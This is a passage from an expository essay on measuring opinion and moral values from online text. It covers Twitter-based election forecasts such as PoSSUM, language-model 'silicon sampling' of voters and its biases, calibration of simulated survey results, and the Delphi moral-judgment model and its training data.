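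The best of the Twitter estimates came close to FiveThirtyEight's forecast, which is remarkable for data that cost about a cent per person. The larger sample did worse than the smaller one. Only 14% of its 90% intervals for the margin contained the true value, compared with 65% for the smaller sample. One would expect such false confidence from Meng's identity, although the larger sample also had fewer tweets per person.

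The correlation of 0.99 between estimated and actual margins is less impressive than it seems, because states mostly vote as they did last time and the model included each state's 2016 result. A fairer test is how well the model explained states' departures from the national swing. It explained 22% of that variation for the Democrats and rather more than 40% for the Republicans, compared with about 60% for FiveThirtyEight.

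Testing this method on a past election is also a problem because gpt-3.5-turbo's training data ran to September 2021 and so included the result. Cerina and Duch think it far-fetched that the model would adjust its labels for thousands of separate users to match the overall result, but they don't rule it out. They offer their next poll as the better test.

### PoSSUM in 2024

The two researchers published their 2024 election estimates during the campaign, which Gayo-Avello had been asking forecasters to do since 2012. Their system, PoSSUM, used a version of GPT-4o whose training data ended in October 2023, nine months before Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate.

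PoSSUM looked for users in two ways (Cerina, 2025). Half of its search allowance went to tweets about the candidates, and half to whatever topics were trending that day, such as sport and celebrities, to reach people who pay less attention to politics. The language model discarded organisations, bots and people outside the United States. It then inferred each remaining user's sex, age, income, ethnicity and 2020 vote, and dropped the user if the quota for that combination was already full. For each user it kept, it inferred a 2024 vote from 20 more tweets, or 40 if the user had come from a trending topic. MRP filled the gaps left by empty quotas. This version relied on the inferred 2020 vote instead of the anchor to national polls.

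The early results were similar to those of other polls. In *The 2024 US Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll*, Cerina and Duch put Donald Trump on 47.2% and Harris on 46.4% in August, and Trump on 46.8% and Harris on 47.6% in September. The final poll covered about 1,050 users between 17 and 26 October. It gave Trump a 65% chance of winning and predicted the right winner in 50 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, DC), missing only Nevada.

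Predicting the same winning party as in 2020 would have got 45 of the 51 right, because six states switched parties. PoSSUM got five of those six right. This is a success, but a smaller one than five independent correct predictions would be, because all six states were close and all moved towards Trump together.

PoSSUM's national estimate was less accurate. It showed the margin moving 2.5 points towards Trump since 2020, but the actual shift was 5.9 points. Biden had won by about 4.5 points, so PoSSUM's final estimate put Harris about 2 points ahead in the popular vote, which Trump won by about 1.5. YouGov, a well-regarded online pollster, overestimated Harris's margin by slightly more.

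PoSSUM's estimates of the state margins had an RMSE of 7.3 points, while repeating each state's 2020 margin would have given about 5. Most of the error came from safe states, where the model pulled its estimates too far towards the average, and this rarely changes who wins. In the seven swing states its RMSE was about 3 points, slightly better than repeating the 2020 margins, but it put those states in the wrong order. Only 61% of the results fell within its 90% intervals.

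Cerina also compared PoSSUM with 137 pollsters, each in the states where that pollster had polled. PoSSUM's RMSE was 3.3 points lower than that of CNN's pollster, 1.1 lower than YouGov's and 0.5 lower than the *New York Times* and Siena College's. It was 1.4 points higher than Emerson's and 2.2 higher than AtlasIntel's. Overall, PoSSUM was about as accurate as the average pollster. That was a low standard, because the ordinary polls that year all leaned towards Harris, but no tweet-count forecast published before the earlier elections came close to meeting a similar one.

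The source of the accuracy is harder to identify. The model inferred each vote under four prompts and took the majority answer, and one of the prompts included the 2020 result in the user's state. The final estimates also kept users for whom the model rated its answers as highly speculative, meaning that their posts contained almost no evidence. Cerina concedes that a language model given a list of demographic traits and no tweets might have done as well. He could not test this on equal terms afterwards because OpenAI had changed the model.

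### Well-being by county

Elections are an easy test for these methods because people post so much about them. Life satisfaction is more similar to values, and it has no official count. In *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*, Jaidka and colleagues (2020) used 1.5 billion tweets to estimate well-being in 1,208 US counties and checked the estimates against Gallup telephone surveys of 1.7 million people.

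Word lists of the kind that failed in Texas and Massachusetts failed here too. Some rated counties as happier where residents told Gallup they were less satisfied. The errors came largely from a few very common words, such as "lol" and "love", whose use varies with region, culture and income for reasons that have little to do with contentment. Removing three of the most frequent words improved the estimates noticeably. Models trained on data to recognize language associated with well-being did much better, with correlations of up to 0.64 with Gallup's figures.

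A correlation of 0.64 accounts for about 41% of the variation between counties. The overall level of satisfaction still has to come from the survey, just as Biden's national share had to come from the polls.

Weighting does not always improve predictions either. In *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) weighted Twitter users to match their counties' populations, then used the weighted data to predict four county health measures, including life satisfaction. Standard weighting didn't help and often made the predictions worse. The weights were wrong because many demographic cells had very few users and because software that estimates people's age or income tends to guess too close to the average. After the researchers merged sparse cells and corrected for this tendency, weighting helped, and the variation explained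 in life satisfaction rose by about half.

### What the corrections need

Correcting by demographic group requires putting people in the right groups. PoSSUM estimated that Hispanic voters had moved 1.1 points towards Trump since 2020, while the average of other polls showed a move of 18.9 points. For Black voters, its estimate almost exactly matched the polling average. Cerina suspects that the language model misclassified many right-leaning Hispanic users as white, partly because it associated being from a minority with not being Republican. If so, users' politics affected the ethnicity they were assigned, and no later weighting could recover the missing Hispanic Trump voters. An estimate of values would run the same risk wherever a stereotype links a group to a view, as with religion and abortion. The problem is worse for much of a web corpus, because anonymous comments and product reviews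 come with no profile from which to infer the writer's demographic group.

The analyst also needs to know how many people of each type there are. The Census Bureau supplies these counts for age, sex, race and education in the United States. Cerina and Duch call the lack of such figures one of the greatest obstacles to using their method elsewhere, because most countries have no recent public data detailed enough. A census may also omit the traits that best predict values. American censuses do not ask about religion, so an analyst would have to take its distribution from a survey.

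Adjusting for demographics can leave most of the bias in place, even when the demographic data are good. Metrick and Wang (2026), in *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data*, applied MRP to the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey, keeping only people whom public records confirmed as voters. They adjusted for age, sex, race, education and how each district had voted before, but not for each person's own party or past vote. Their estimates of the Republican share were 16 to 18 points too low on average, in both 2020 and 2024. Respondents had reported their own votes, so the error can't be explained by misreading whom they supported. Republicans were less likely to be in the data than Democrats with the same demographics in districts with similar voting histories.

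Metrick and Wang then worked out what correction would have fixed the 2020 estimates and applied it unchanged to 2024. It works on log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a share p, and it shifts every district towards the Republicans and spreads the districts further apart:

corrected log-odds = (estimated log-odds + 0.752) / 0.725

The correction changes an estimate of 35% Republican, which has log-odds of −0.619, to log-odds of 0.183, or about 55%. With this correction, the RMSE for 2024 was 4.1 points, and 98% of districts fell within their 95% bands. The estimates were still 1.6 points too low on average, and several of the largest errors were in districts that had swung the most since 2020. Using the 2020 results as the forecast would probably have been about as accurate, since the typical district moved only a couple of points. But the test does show that a survey's bias can be stable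 enough to measure once and subtract four years later.

That stability was found in a survey that recruits in much the same way each time. Posting on X went from leaning Democratic to leaning Republican over the same four years. The bias can even differ within a platform in a single year. *X Polls Skew Political Realities of US Presidential Elections* (Grabowicz, 2024) reports that users cast over 20 million votes in informal polls on Twitter before the 2020 election, and that together these polls gave Trump a landslide. Cerina and Duch's sample from the same site in the same months leaned heavily toward Biden, so subtracting a single "Twitter bias" could not have corrected both.

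Values have no past result to calibrate on, so a designer would have to use a survey instead. That can work for one question at a time. Pew's figure of 4% who think eating meat is wrong could set the national level, and posts might then help show in which states or age groups the view is more common. But a designer who already has the survey needs the posts only for such detail, and answering a thousand moral questions would require a survey result for each. Applying one question's correction to another would be risky, because different people post about different topics.

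The hardest requirement to meet is that, within each cell, people who post hold the same views as people who don't, or differ only in ways that an anchor can correct. Cerina and Duch list subjects on which they expect their method to fail outright. Some are taboo, such as support for political violence or private behaviour that others see as immoral. Others are too dull to post about, such as brands of razor and kinds of bread. Many values and norms are also either risky to admit or too obvious to mention. Weighting can give more influence to the few people in a cell who post such a view, but it can't recover a view that nobody in the cell has posted.

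## Simulated voters: asking language models how people will vote

PoSSUM used a language model to read the posts of real accounts. In a cheaper method that doesn't need accounts, researchers describe a voter to a language model, ask how that person would vote, and repeat this for thousands of voters. The answers form a sample of simulated respondents, called a silicon sample. Polling companies such as Ipsos and Qualtrics already market simulated panels to supplement or replace real respondents.

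### From a profile to a population

Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, simulated the 2021 Czech parliamentary election. They took 3,880 respondents from a representative survey and turned ten facts about each into a short text in Czech. One text describes a 43-year-old man who left school without graduating, works full time, lives in a village in the Beroun district and is rather uninterested in politics. The text ends with "I voted for", and the model then gives the probability that he voted at all and, if he did, the probability that he voted for each party.

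Multiplying the two probabilities gives his contribution to the forecast. For example, a 60% chance of voting and a 50% chance of choosing the populist party ANO if he votes would add 0.3 of a vote to ANO. The researchers add up these fractions for each party across all respondents and divide by the total to get the party's share.

The survey supplies the people, but their votes come from the model, which learned about voting largely from web text. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, who introduced the method, separate the two parts:

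P(vote) = sum over profiles of P(vote | profile) × P(profile)

A survey or census gives P(profile), the share of the population with each profile, and the language model estimates P(vote | profile), how people with that profile vote. Combining the two is the post-stratification step of MRP, with the model's estimates in place of poll responses.

In silicon sampling, researchers prompt a language model with the demographic profiles of real survey respondents and ask it to answer as they would. Argyle and colleagues proposed this method because internet users are not representative of the electorate. Like other demographic weighting, it corrects for some groups having written more of the text than others, but not for differences within each group between the people who write online and those who don't.

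Models also learn about a group from what other people write about it. Neruda and colleagues point out that every Czech election produces thousands of articles linking demographic traits to votes. Many such articles report polls, so a simulated voter may partly be repeating what real respondents told a pollster. That makes elections an easy case, because a model has much less to repeat when no pollster has asked the question.

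### Algorithmic fidelity

Argyle and colleagues, at Brigham Young University, tested the "algorithmic fidelity" of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They used the term for how closely the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model match those in human groups. They set four criteria, none with a numerical threshold. Readers should be unable to tell simulated answers from human ones, and should be able to infer the simulated person's background from the answers. The answers should follow naturally from the profile given to the model, and the patterns linking traits, views and behaviour should match those in human data.

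In one test, GPT-3 and real Americans each listed four words describing Democrats or Republicans. Other people then guessed which lists a person had written. They guessed "human" for 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's.

The voting test used profiles from the American National Election Studies (ANES). The profiles included race, sex, age, church attendance, interest in politics, ideology and party. The table compares the Republican candidate's share of the two-party vote among the respondents and among their simulated counterparts.

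| Election | Reported by respondents | Simulated | Individual votes that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 85% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 87% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 89% |

GPT-3's training data ended in 2019, so only the 2020 test involved an election it could not have read about. That year had the best match for individuals and the worst for the total. The two can easily go together. If a simulation wrongly gives 8.5% of respondents to Trump and 2.5% to Biden, it gets 89% of votes right and Trump's share wrong by 6 points. (The simulated 47.2% happens to be close to Trump's national share, but the people it was simulating had reported voting for him less often.)

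The profiles also came close to revealing the vote, because they included the person's party. In 2020, GPT-3 matched the votes of 97% of strong partisans but only 53% of independents, little better than chance. Forecasters need the most help with people whose party doesn't determine their vote.

### Right on average, wrong about groups

The best-known critique came from Bisbee and colleagues, who gave ChatGPT the profiles of ANES respondents from 2016 and 2020 and asked how warmly each person felt towards various social and political groups, from 0 to 100. According to Neruda and colleagues, the simulated averages could match the human ones, but the answers varied much less. Bisbee and colleagues also ran regressions, which estimate how a rating changes with one trait, such as age, when the others stay the same. Nearly half of the coefficients differed significantly from those in the human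 data, and about a third of these had the opposite sign, so a researcher using the simulation could have concluded, for example, that older people felt warmer towards a group when they felt cooler.

Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, offer an explanation for the missing variety. Suppose a proportion p of a group holds a view, and a model gives that view with probability q. The chance that the model's answer matches a random member's is

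qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

If 80% of a group hold one view and 20% hold another, a model that predicts each member's view in those proportions is right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a model that always predicts the majority view is right 80% of the time. Rewarding a model for correct answers therefore pushes it towards the most common view in each group, even if it has learned the true proportions.

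This argument fits a model's initial training, when it learns to predict text, less well than later stages. Developers penalise the model heavily for ruling out a word that then appears, so its best strategy is to match the proportions in which words actually appear. The push towards the majority is more likely to come from later training on human ratings, or from researchers who record only the most likely answer. Both would under-represent minority views most. Only 7% of Americans under 30 told Pew that eating meat is morally wrong, and an even smaller share of older people did. A model that gave the most likely answer for each age group would report that nobody holds this view.

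Newer models can still misjudge groups of voters even when their overall totals are close. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, the profiles of ANES respondents from 2012, 2016 and 2020. In 2020, each model got about 85% of individual votes right. Claude's estimate of the overall Democratic share was never more than 3.1 points off, but it was 8.5 to 10.6 points too low among men and too high among women. The simulated gap between men and women was about three times the real one.

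A simulation can understate variety within groups while overstating the differences between them. When Qi and colleagues gave Claude only a voter's gender, it assigned every man to one party and every woman to the other in all 20 attempts. Leaving gender out of the full profile cut the largest gender error by 42% with almost no loss of accuracy. But leaving out race made the simulated Democratic share among Black voters 18.5 points too low, when it had been within a point with race included. An analyst needs real votes to check against to know which traits to leave out.

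Asking Claude five times about each respondent did not help, because it gave the same vote every time for over 99% of them. Instructing it to represent the voter's racial or ethnic community fairly made its predictions worse. Its overestimate of Democratic support among Native Americans in 2020 rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points, although the sample included only 89 Native Americans.

### Remembering an election and forecasting one

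A model can reproduce a past election because its training data included the result. Neruda and colleagues tested for this by asking models directly how the 2021 Czech election had gone. GPT-4.1, whose training data ran to June 2024, gave party shares with a mean absolute error of 0.5 percentage points. The best simulations with profiles had an error of about 2.5 points, which is as good as the last polls before the election, but unlike the polls, the simulations were not forecasts.

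The researchers present their work as a way to explore what models have learned, and argue that profiles add detail that a direct question can't provide. Their simulations reproduced the main blocs of Czech politics, with support for parties that share voters rising and falling together. They say the models did this without access to electoral statistics, but a model that can almost recite the result was evidently trained on some, and probably on analyses of who voted for whom as well.

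A model doesn't have this help with a new election. It still relies on the old associations between traits and votes, and its predictions will be off for any group that has changed its mind since the training data ended. Forecasts of elections held after that date are therefore much better evidence.

Jiang, Wei and Zhang (2024), in *Donald Trumps in the Virtual Polls*, finished a forecast by 30 October 2024, six days before the US presidential election. They gave GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, the profiles of 6,571 ANES respondents from 2020 and had it choose between Harris and Trump for each one. In one version, the prompt also told the model to consider how the voter's state usually votes. Another version left out that instruction and blended the simulated vote shares with past results. The table shows how many states each version got wrong, counting Washington, DC,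 as a state. The 2024 figures come from comparing the published forecast with the result.

| Version | 2016 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 8 | 8 | not published by state |
| Profile and state's voting history in the prompt | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Profile only, blended with past results | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All the versions correctly predicted that Trump would win. The two published state forecasts also did better than repeating the 2020 map, which would have missed six states. The version with voting history in the prompt missed Georgia, Michigan and Nevada. The blend missed Nevada and New Hampshire, but it was 80% past results and only 20% simulation. Repeating the 2016 map would have missed only Nevada, though nobody could have known beforehand that 2016 was the better year to copy.

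That version's vote shares were far from realistic. It gave Trump 88% in Texas, where polls had him at 51%, and every vote in Nebraska. A simulation that picks each person's most likely vote can predict a state's winner correctly and still badly misjudge how its voters are split, which is usually what an analyst of values would care about.

Other forecasts leaned toward Harris. Aaru, a company that sells simulated audiences, gave her a 50.5% chance of winning three days before the vote. The day before the vote, its model had her ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, all of which she lost. One election can't refute a forecast of nearly even odds, but missing four close states provides no evidence that the model was better than polls.

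In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) studied a simpler method that uses no profiles. Throughout the 2024 campaign, another team had asked models to predict how voters would answer exit-poll questions, including whether they viewed each candidate favourably. Parikh and colleagues compared the predictions with five ordinary polls from July to October, rather than with the exit polls. All nine models they could assess overstated Harris's favourability. The median prediction was about 60%, some 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted over 80%. Errors for Trump were smaller and less consistent.

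Some of the models could search the web, where current polls were easy to find, but these were not consistently more accurate than the others, so old training data can't fully explain the errors.

### Other countries and other questions

Simulations do less well outside the United States, whose two-party system is unusually well documented in English. Li and colleagues describe a study of Germany's 2017 election in which von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz gave GPT-3.5 profiles of 1,905 voters, including their ideology and party. The model predicted their votes better than chance, which is a low standard. Von der Heyde and colleagues also simulated the 2024 European Parliament elections, and Qi and colleagues report that the accuracy of those simulations varied substantially between countries and languages.

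*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Taiwan's 2024 election survey to test models that were given much more than a demographic profile. The models saw each respondent's answers to 28 questions and the national distribution of answers, then predicted that person's answers to 14 other questions. The best model got 52% exactly right. Always guessing the most common answer would have got 47%, and a random forest, a standard statistical method, got 58% after learning from about 960 respondents.

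The gap was widest on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China, where the models averaged 23% and the random forest 56%. This is the central division in Taiwanese politics. The researchers suspect that safety training made the models hedge. Anyone who already has a thousand completed questionnaires would get better predictions by using them directly than by asking a language model.

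Verasight, an American survey company, has compared simulated answers with those of its own respondents. It sells access to real people and so has an interest in the outcome, but it describes its prompts and reports where simulation does well. For *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), it surveyed 1,500 adults and simulated each of them with several OpenAI models. The average error ranged from 4 to 23 points across models. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, was the most accurate, ahead of the newer GPT-5. It estimated approval of President Trump at 39%, compared with 42% in the survey, but estimated disapproval among Black respondents at 85%, compared with 70%.

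Morris also asked about a proposal to limit local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes, a debate too recent for the model's training data to include much about it.

| Answer | Real respondents | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Limit zoning rules | 28% | 59% |
| Keep them unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know | 29% | 0% |

The simulation reversed the leading answer and showed a clear majority for change where many people were unsure. Many questions about values are similar, because people have not thought much about them and would say so if asked.

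In a larger comparison, *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff, 2026) compared GPT-5.2's answers with those of 2,000 adults on questions submitted by outside researchers. The average error was 14.5 points across 305 answer options. Each question had about six options, so the average option drew only about 17% of answers. Errors averaged 12.1 points on politics and 23.4 on health care. The error was only 3.4 points on whether capitalism works for the average American, but 30 points on people's experiences of inadequate medical care.

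Morris and Leff conclude that simulation works only when there is text about how groups differ on a question and the groups really do differ. Party politics usually meets both conditions, but a person's experience of a hospital depends on many things that no demographic profile includes.

### Many ways to simulate the same people

Simulating respondents requires choosing a model, a prompt, which traits to include, and how much randomness to allow. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much these choices matter. He started with 85 people's answers to questions about whether the world is just and about their feelings towards Black and white Americans. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.26. He then simulated the same people in 252 ways and got correlations from −0.40 to 0.78.

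The closest result was 0.24, from GPT-3.5 with its temperature (the setting for randomness) at 1. At 0.5 the result was 0.00, and at 1.5 it was −0.18. A researcher could defend any of the three settings, and so could report a positive relationship, none, or a negative one.

The human data come from only 85 people, so chance affects them too. When Cummins split the sample in half at random, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The simulations were typically off by 0.26, so they did about as well as a small group of real people. But the versions that most often did better than the human half used little or no demographic information, which undermines the idea that they were simulating particular people.

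Cummins also repeated part of Argyle and colleagues' work, in which GPT-3 had reproduced how strongly a set of traits and political views went together. The original simulation correlated at 0.72 with the human pattern. Of 66 new versions, 53 gave usable results, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.84. The forecasters who counted German tweets could also choose parties and dates, but simulation offers many more choices.

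It helps somewhat to choose the best version on some of the data and test it on the rest. With 500 respondents, the version that did best on one half scored 0.88 on that half and 0.80 on the other. With the 85 respondents, the best version was almost exactly right on one half, but on the other it gave a correlation of −0.02 when the true correlation was 0.36.

### Pilot studies and calibration

The case for simulation is strongest when mistakes would do little harm. Argyle and colleagues' word-list study cost $29 in GPT-3 fees. They suggest using simulations to try out question wording and find relationships worth testing before paying real respondents. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) adds that simulated people can't refuse to answer, and that researchers could use them to explore historical counterfactuals or pilot large policy changes. However, simulation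 doesn't remove non-response bias if the people who refused surveys also wrote less of the model's training text.

Cummins describes work by Hewitt and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to simulate 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples. The simulated effects correlated at 0.85 with the 476 real ones, and GPT-4 predicted them at least as well as human forecasters did, although it tended to exaggerate their size. An experiment compares two groups who see different messages, so a bias that affects both equally cancels out, but the same bias would remain in an estimate of how many people hold a view.

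Language models have also done well at simulating respondents in market research. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method tested on 57 surveys about personal-care products. The method has models reply in their own words, then converts the replies to ratings. Its ranking of products by how likely people were to buy them reached about 90% of the reliability that people achieve when they answer the same questions twice.

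*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares quick and slow ways of generating simulated respondents with GPT-5.4. It finds the quick way at least as accurate, but the respondents generated either way still differed meaningfully from human samples.

Even in a pilot study, simulated answers can mislead researchers about how many people to survey. The number needed to detect a given difference grows with the square of the spread in the answers, so if simulated answers have half the true spread, researchers will plan for a quarter of the respondents they need.

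Researchers who want an estimate rather than a pilot can use past surveys to measure how wrong simulations tend to be. Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, show how to turn those errors into a valid margin of error. Suppose a model's simulated answers put a group's average warmth towards immigrants at 60, with a 95% interval from 59.5 to 60.5 that accounts only for randomness in the simulation. The analyst then simulates answers to earlier questions that real people have answered, and finds that the simulated average was within 12 points of the human average for 90% of the questions. Adding 12 points on each side gives an interval from 47.5 to 72.5.

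In general, if the simulated interval runs from L to U and D is the error that past questions stayed within, the calibrated interval is

[L − D, U + D]

The original interval fails at most 5% of the time, and the new error exceeds D about 10% of the time. The calibrated interval should therefore contain the true average at least 85% of the time, apart from a correction for the limited number of past questions. The full method also tracks the direction of past errors, so it can shift the interval if the model usually errs in one direction.

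Tan and Zrnic tried this on Bisbee and colleagues' data, using 33 averages from an earlier survey to calibrate estimates for a later one. Intervals that treated the simulated answers as real were far too narrow and missed the human averages. The calibrated intervals covered them at the intended rate but were much wider. Generating more simulated people can shrink the 59.5-to-60.5 interval to almost zero width, but it does not change the 12 points.

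The guarantee requires the new question to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that any of them could just as well have been the new one. A new round of a long-running survey may come close to meeting this condition. The zoning question would not if the past questions were all about presidents and parties. To calibrate a simulation of moral views, an analyst would need human answers to many moral questions of the same kind, from the same population, and some reason to think the model's errors on the next question will be similar.

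## Delphi: learning moral judgments from forum posts and paid annotators

Calibrating a simulation of moral views requires human answers to many moral questions. In 2021, researchers in Seattle assembled 1.7 million such answers to train Delphi, a model that takes a short description of an act and outputs a moral judgment of it. Paid annotators supplied the answers. Others had hoped to learn norms from text without asking anyone.

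### Learning norms from stories

In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison hypothesised that a machine able to understand stories could learn the values that a culture holds tacitly. A robot sent to fetch a prescription drug as fast as possible might rob the pharmacy, because robbery may take less time than queueing and paying, and the robot's instructions don't rule it out. But in almost any account of a trip to the pharmacy, the customer waits in line and pays. Riedl and Harrison had crowd workers write simple stories about such errands, extracted the usual order of events, and rewarded a simulated agent for following it.

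The argument assumes that stories show approved conduct. Heroes mostly behave as the audience thinks they should, and villains tend to come to a bad end. Stories also help reveal rules that everybody follows but people seldom state, because a storyteller has to take the characters through the ordinary steps. But fiction contains far more murder than life does, and a machine that can't yet distinguish right from wrong may misidentify the villain.

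In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on *Goofus and Gallant*, a comic strip from an American children's magazine in which Gallant always behaves well and Goofus always behaves badly. The classifiers learned to tell the two boys' actions apart and were then tried on unrelated stories. The labels are clean because the strip's creators decided which boy behaves well. For the same reason, the classifiers learned what a magazine wanted to teach children, which may not be what the children's parents think or do.

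### From a forum post to a verdict

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021) merged five existing datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank to capture the judgments of ordinary adults.

| Dataset | Where the situations come from | Examples in the Norm Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Two Reddit forums, an advice column and a collection of short stories | 1,449,134 |
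| Moral Stories | Stories that paid workers wrote around norms from Social Chemistry | 144,000 |
| Scruples | Pairs of actions taken from Reddit anecdotes | 28,296 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Social media posts that may be offensive | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | Short scenarios that paid workers wrote | 20,948 |

Social Chemistry accounts for 87% of the examples, so the origin of its judgments matters most. One of its situations, "getting pissed with spontaneous change of plans", reads like a title from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A paid annotator read the situation and wrote a rule of thumb, that it's okay to change plans if there's a good reason. Jiang and colleagues split the rule into an action and a judgment and made four training examples from it: the action alone, the action as a question, and both again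 with the situation attached. The right answer to all four is "It's okay".

The post is subject to self-selection bias. The poster quarrelled over a change of plans and cared enough to write about it, while people whose plans changed without a quarrel had nothing to post. The annotator then chose what to judge. The poster had apparently asked about getting angry, but the annotator's rule is about the other person's right to change plans. Another annotator might have written that it's rude to cancel at the last minute. None of the forum's own verdicts on the post reached the model.

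Paying annotators brings in some of the people whom a tweet count misses, because a paid worker will give an opinion on changed plans without feeling strongly about them. But the workers are also self-selected, since they signed up to do small tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) report in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that the annotators whose demographics are known were overwhelmingly white and living in the United States. Jiang and colleagues used the judgments without weighting them to match any population.

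The figure of 1.7 million also overstates how many opinions the Norm Bank contains. Social Chemistry has about 292,000 rules, so each rule supplies roughly five examples. Some of these are statements for the model to accept or reject, and the researchers made half of those statements by using software to reverse a rule's judgment. Moral Stories contributes 12,000 stories, each with a good and a bad action, and every action is worded six ways. Rewording helps a model handle questions phrased differently, but it doesn't add new opinions.

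To build Delphi, Jiang and colleagues started from a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter T5 language model that had already learned to answer commonsense questions. They trained it on the Norm Bank for about three days. Given a new description, Delphi outputs a class (good, discretionary or bad) and a short phrase such as "it's rude".

A single verdict does not show how many people disagree with it. If 60% of annotators would call an act wrong and 40% would call it fine, one annotator's label will be "wrong" 60% of the time, and the majority label from three annotators will be "wrong" 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). A model that always gives the most likely answer, as some of the simulated voters did, will output "wrong" every time.

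### What votes on the forum measure

The Scruples dataset preserves disagreement among forum members. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) built it from 32,000 anecdotes on "Am I the Asshole?" and 625,000 judgments by the forum's members, about 20 per anecdote. Members judge who is in the wrong: the author, the other person, both or neither. They disagreed about many of the anecdotes, and the language models of the time predicted their judgments poorly.

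A split of 14 to 6 in the author's favour measures how the people who chose to comment on that anecdote assigned the blame. They had only the author's side of the story and could see earlier comments. The count leaves out people who found the quarrel too trivial to judge. It also doesn't show how common the behaviour is, since users post the conflicts that trouble them or that make a good story. The votes don't reveal members' values either, because people with different values can cast the same vote, as with the Dutch preferences on nursing-home visits.

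Delphi used the part of Scruples in which paid annotators read two short descriptions of actions and picked the less ethical one. It used none of the forum votes. Paid annotators therefore made nearly all of the judgments Delphi learned from, although many of its topics came from the forum.

### How accurate Delphi was, and against what

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi gave the correct judgment 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. Three paid workers rated each of Delphi's written answers to a sample of held-out examples, and the majority found 91.2% of the free-form answers and 94.3% of the yes/no answers acceptable. GPT-3's 60.2% comes from automatic scoring of its choices between fixed labels, and it was given no examples to learn from. When it was given 30 examples and workers rated its written answers in the same way, it scored 82.8%, which put it 10 points behind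 Delphi rather than 33.

Delphi did less well at choosing between "good", "discretionary" and "bad". It got 80.4% right, compared with 40.6% for always choosing the most common class. Merging "good" with "discretionary" raised its score to 93.5%. Jiang and colleagues merged them because the line between the two is often unclear. Eating apples, for example, is good for you but has little moral weight. But people studying values may need that distinction. Merging the classes would hide the difference between Americans who told Pew that eating meat is acceptable and those who said it is not a moral issue.

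All of these tests compare Delphi with more judgments from paid workers. They are good evidence that Delphi learned what such workers think, but they can't detect a bias that the workers share, because they include no data on what Americans in general think.

### Failures and added training

The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers from it. Within days, the website had a disclaimer. Some of the answers were merely odd. For example, Delphi called it okay to spend $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but "wasteful" to spend $15 billion.

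Jiang and colleagues list many of Delphi's failures themselves. Delphi judged practising the drums okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It judged genocide wrong, but okay "if it creates jobs". Evidently, phrases that usually accompany good actions could outweigh the action being judged. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the researchers as saying that Delphi struggles with potentially unlawful acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry.

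Few if any annotators can have thought that job creation excuses genocide, so failures of this kind are measurement error, in which the model mispredicts what its own annotators would say. Other failures reflect who the annotators were. Delphi labeled eating with the left hand in India "normal", although many Indians consider it unclean. Better training on the same judgments might fix the measurement error, but it would do little about failures that come from the choice of annotators.

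The researchers tested Delphi for social bias by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, giving about 8,000 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% overall and 6.1% of those about socio-economic groups. It rejected only 0.2% when the statements said that people *should* have the right. Some of the apparent bias may therefore come from Delphi treating claims about rights as descriptions of how the world is.

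The researchers then trained a second version, Delphi+, on 78,131 queries that the public had typed into the website, most of them about gender, race or other identities. At least three annotators checked each answer, and the training data kept all their judgments rather than only the majority's. Delphi+ rejected 0.7% of the rights statements, with almost no change in accuracy on the Norm Bank. Visitors trying to provoke a machine are a poor sample of the public, but their queries were well suited to finding its faults.

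The work eventually appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). The paper notes that millions of people already use chatbots and similar systems to help them make decisions.

### The dispute over Delphi

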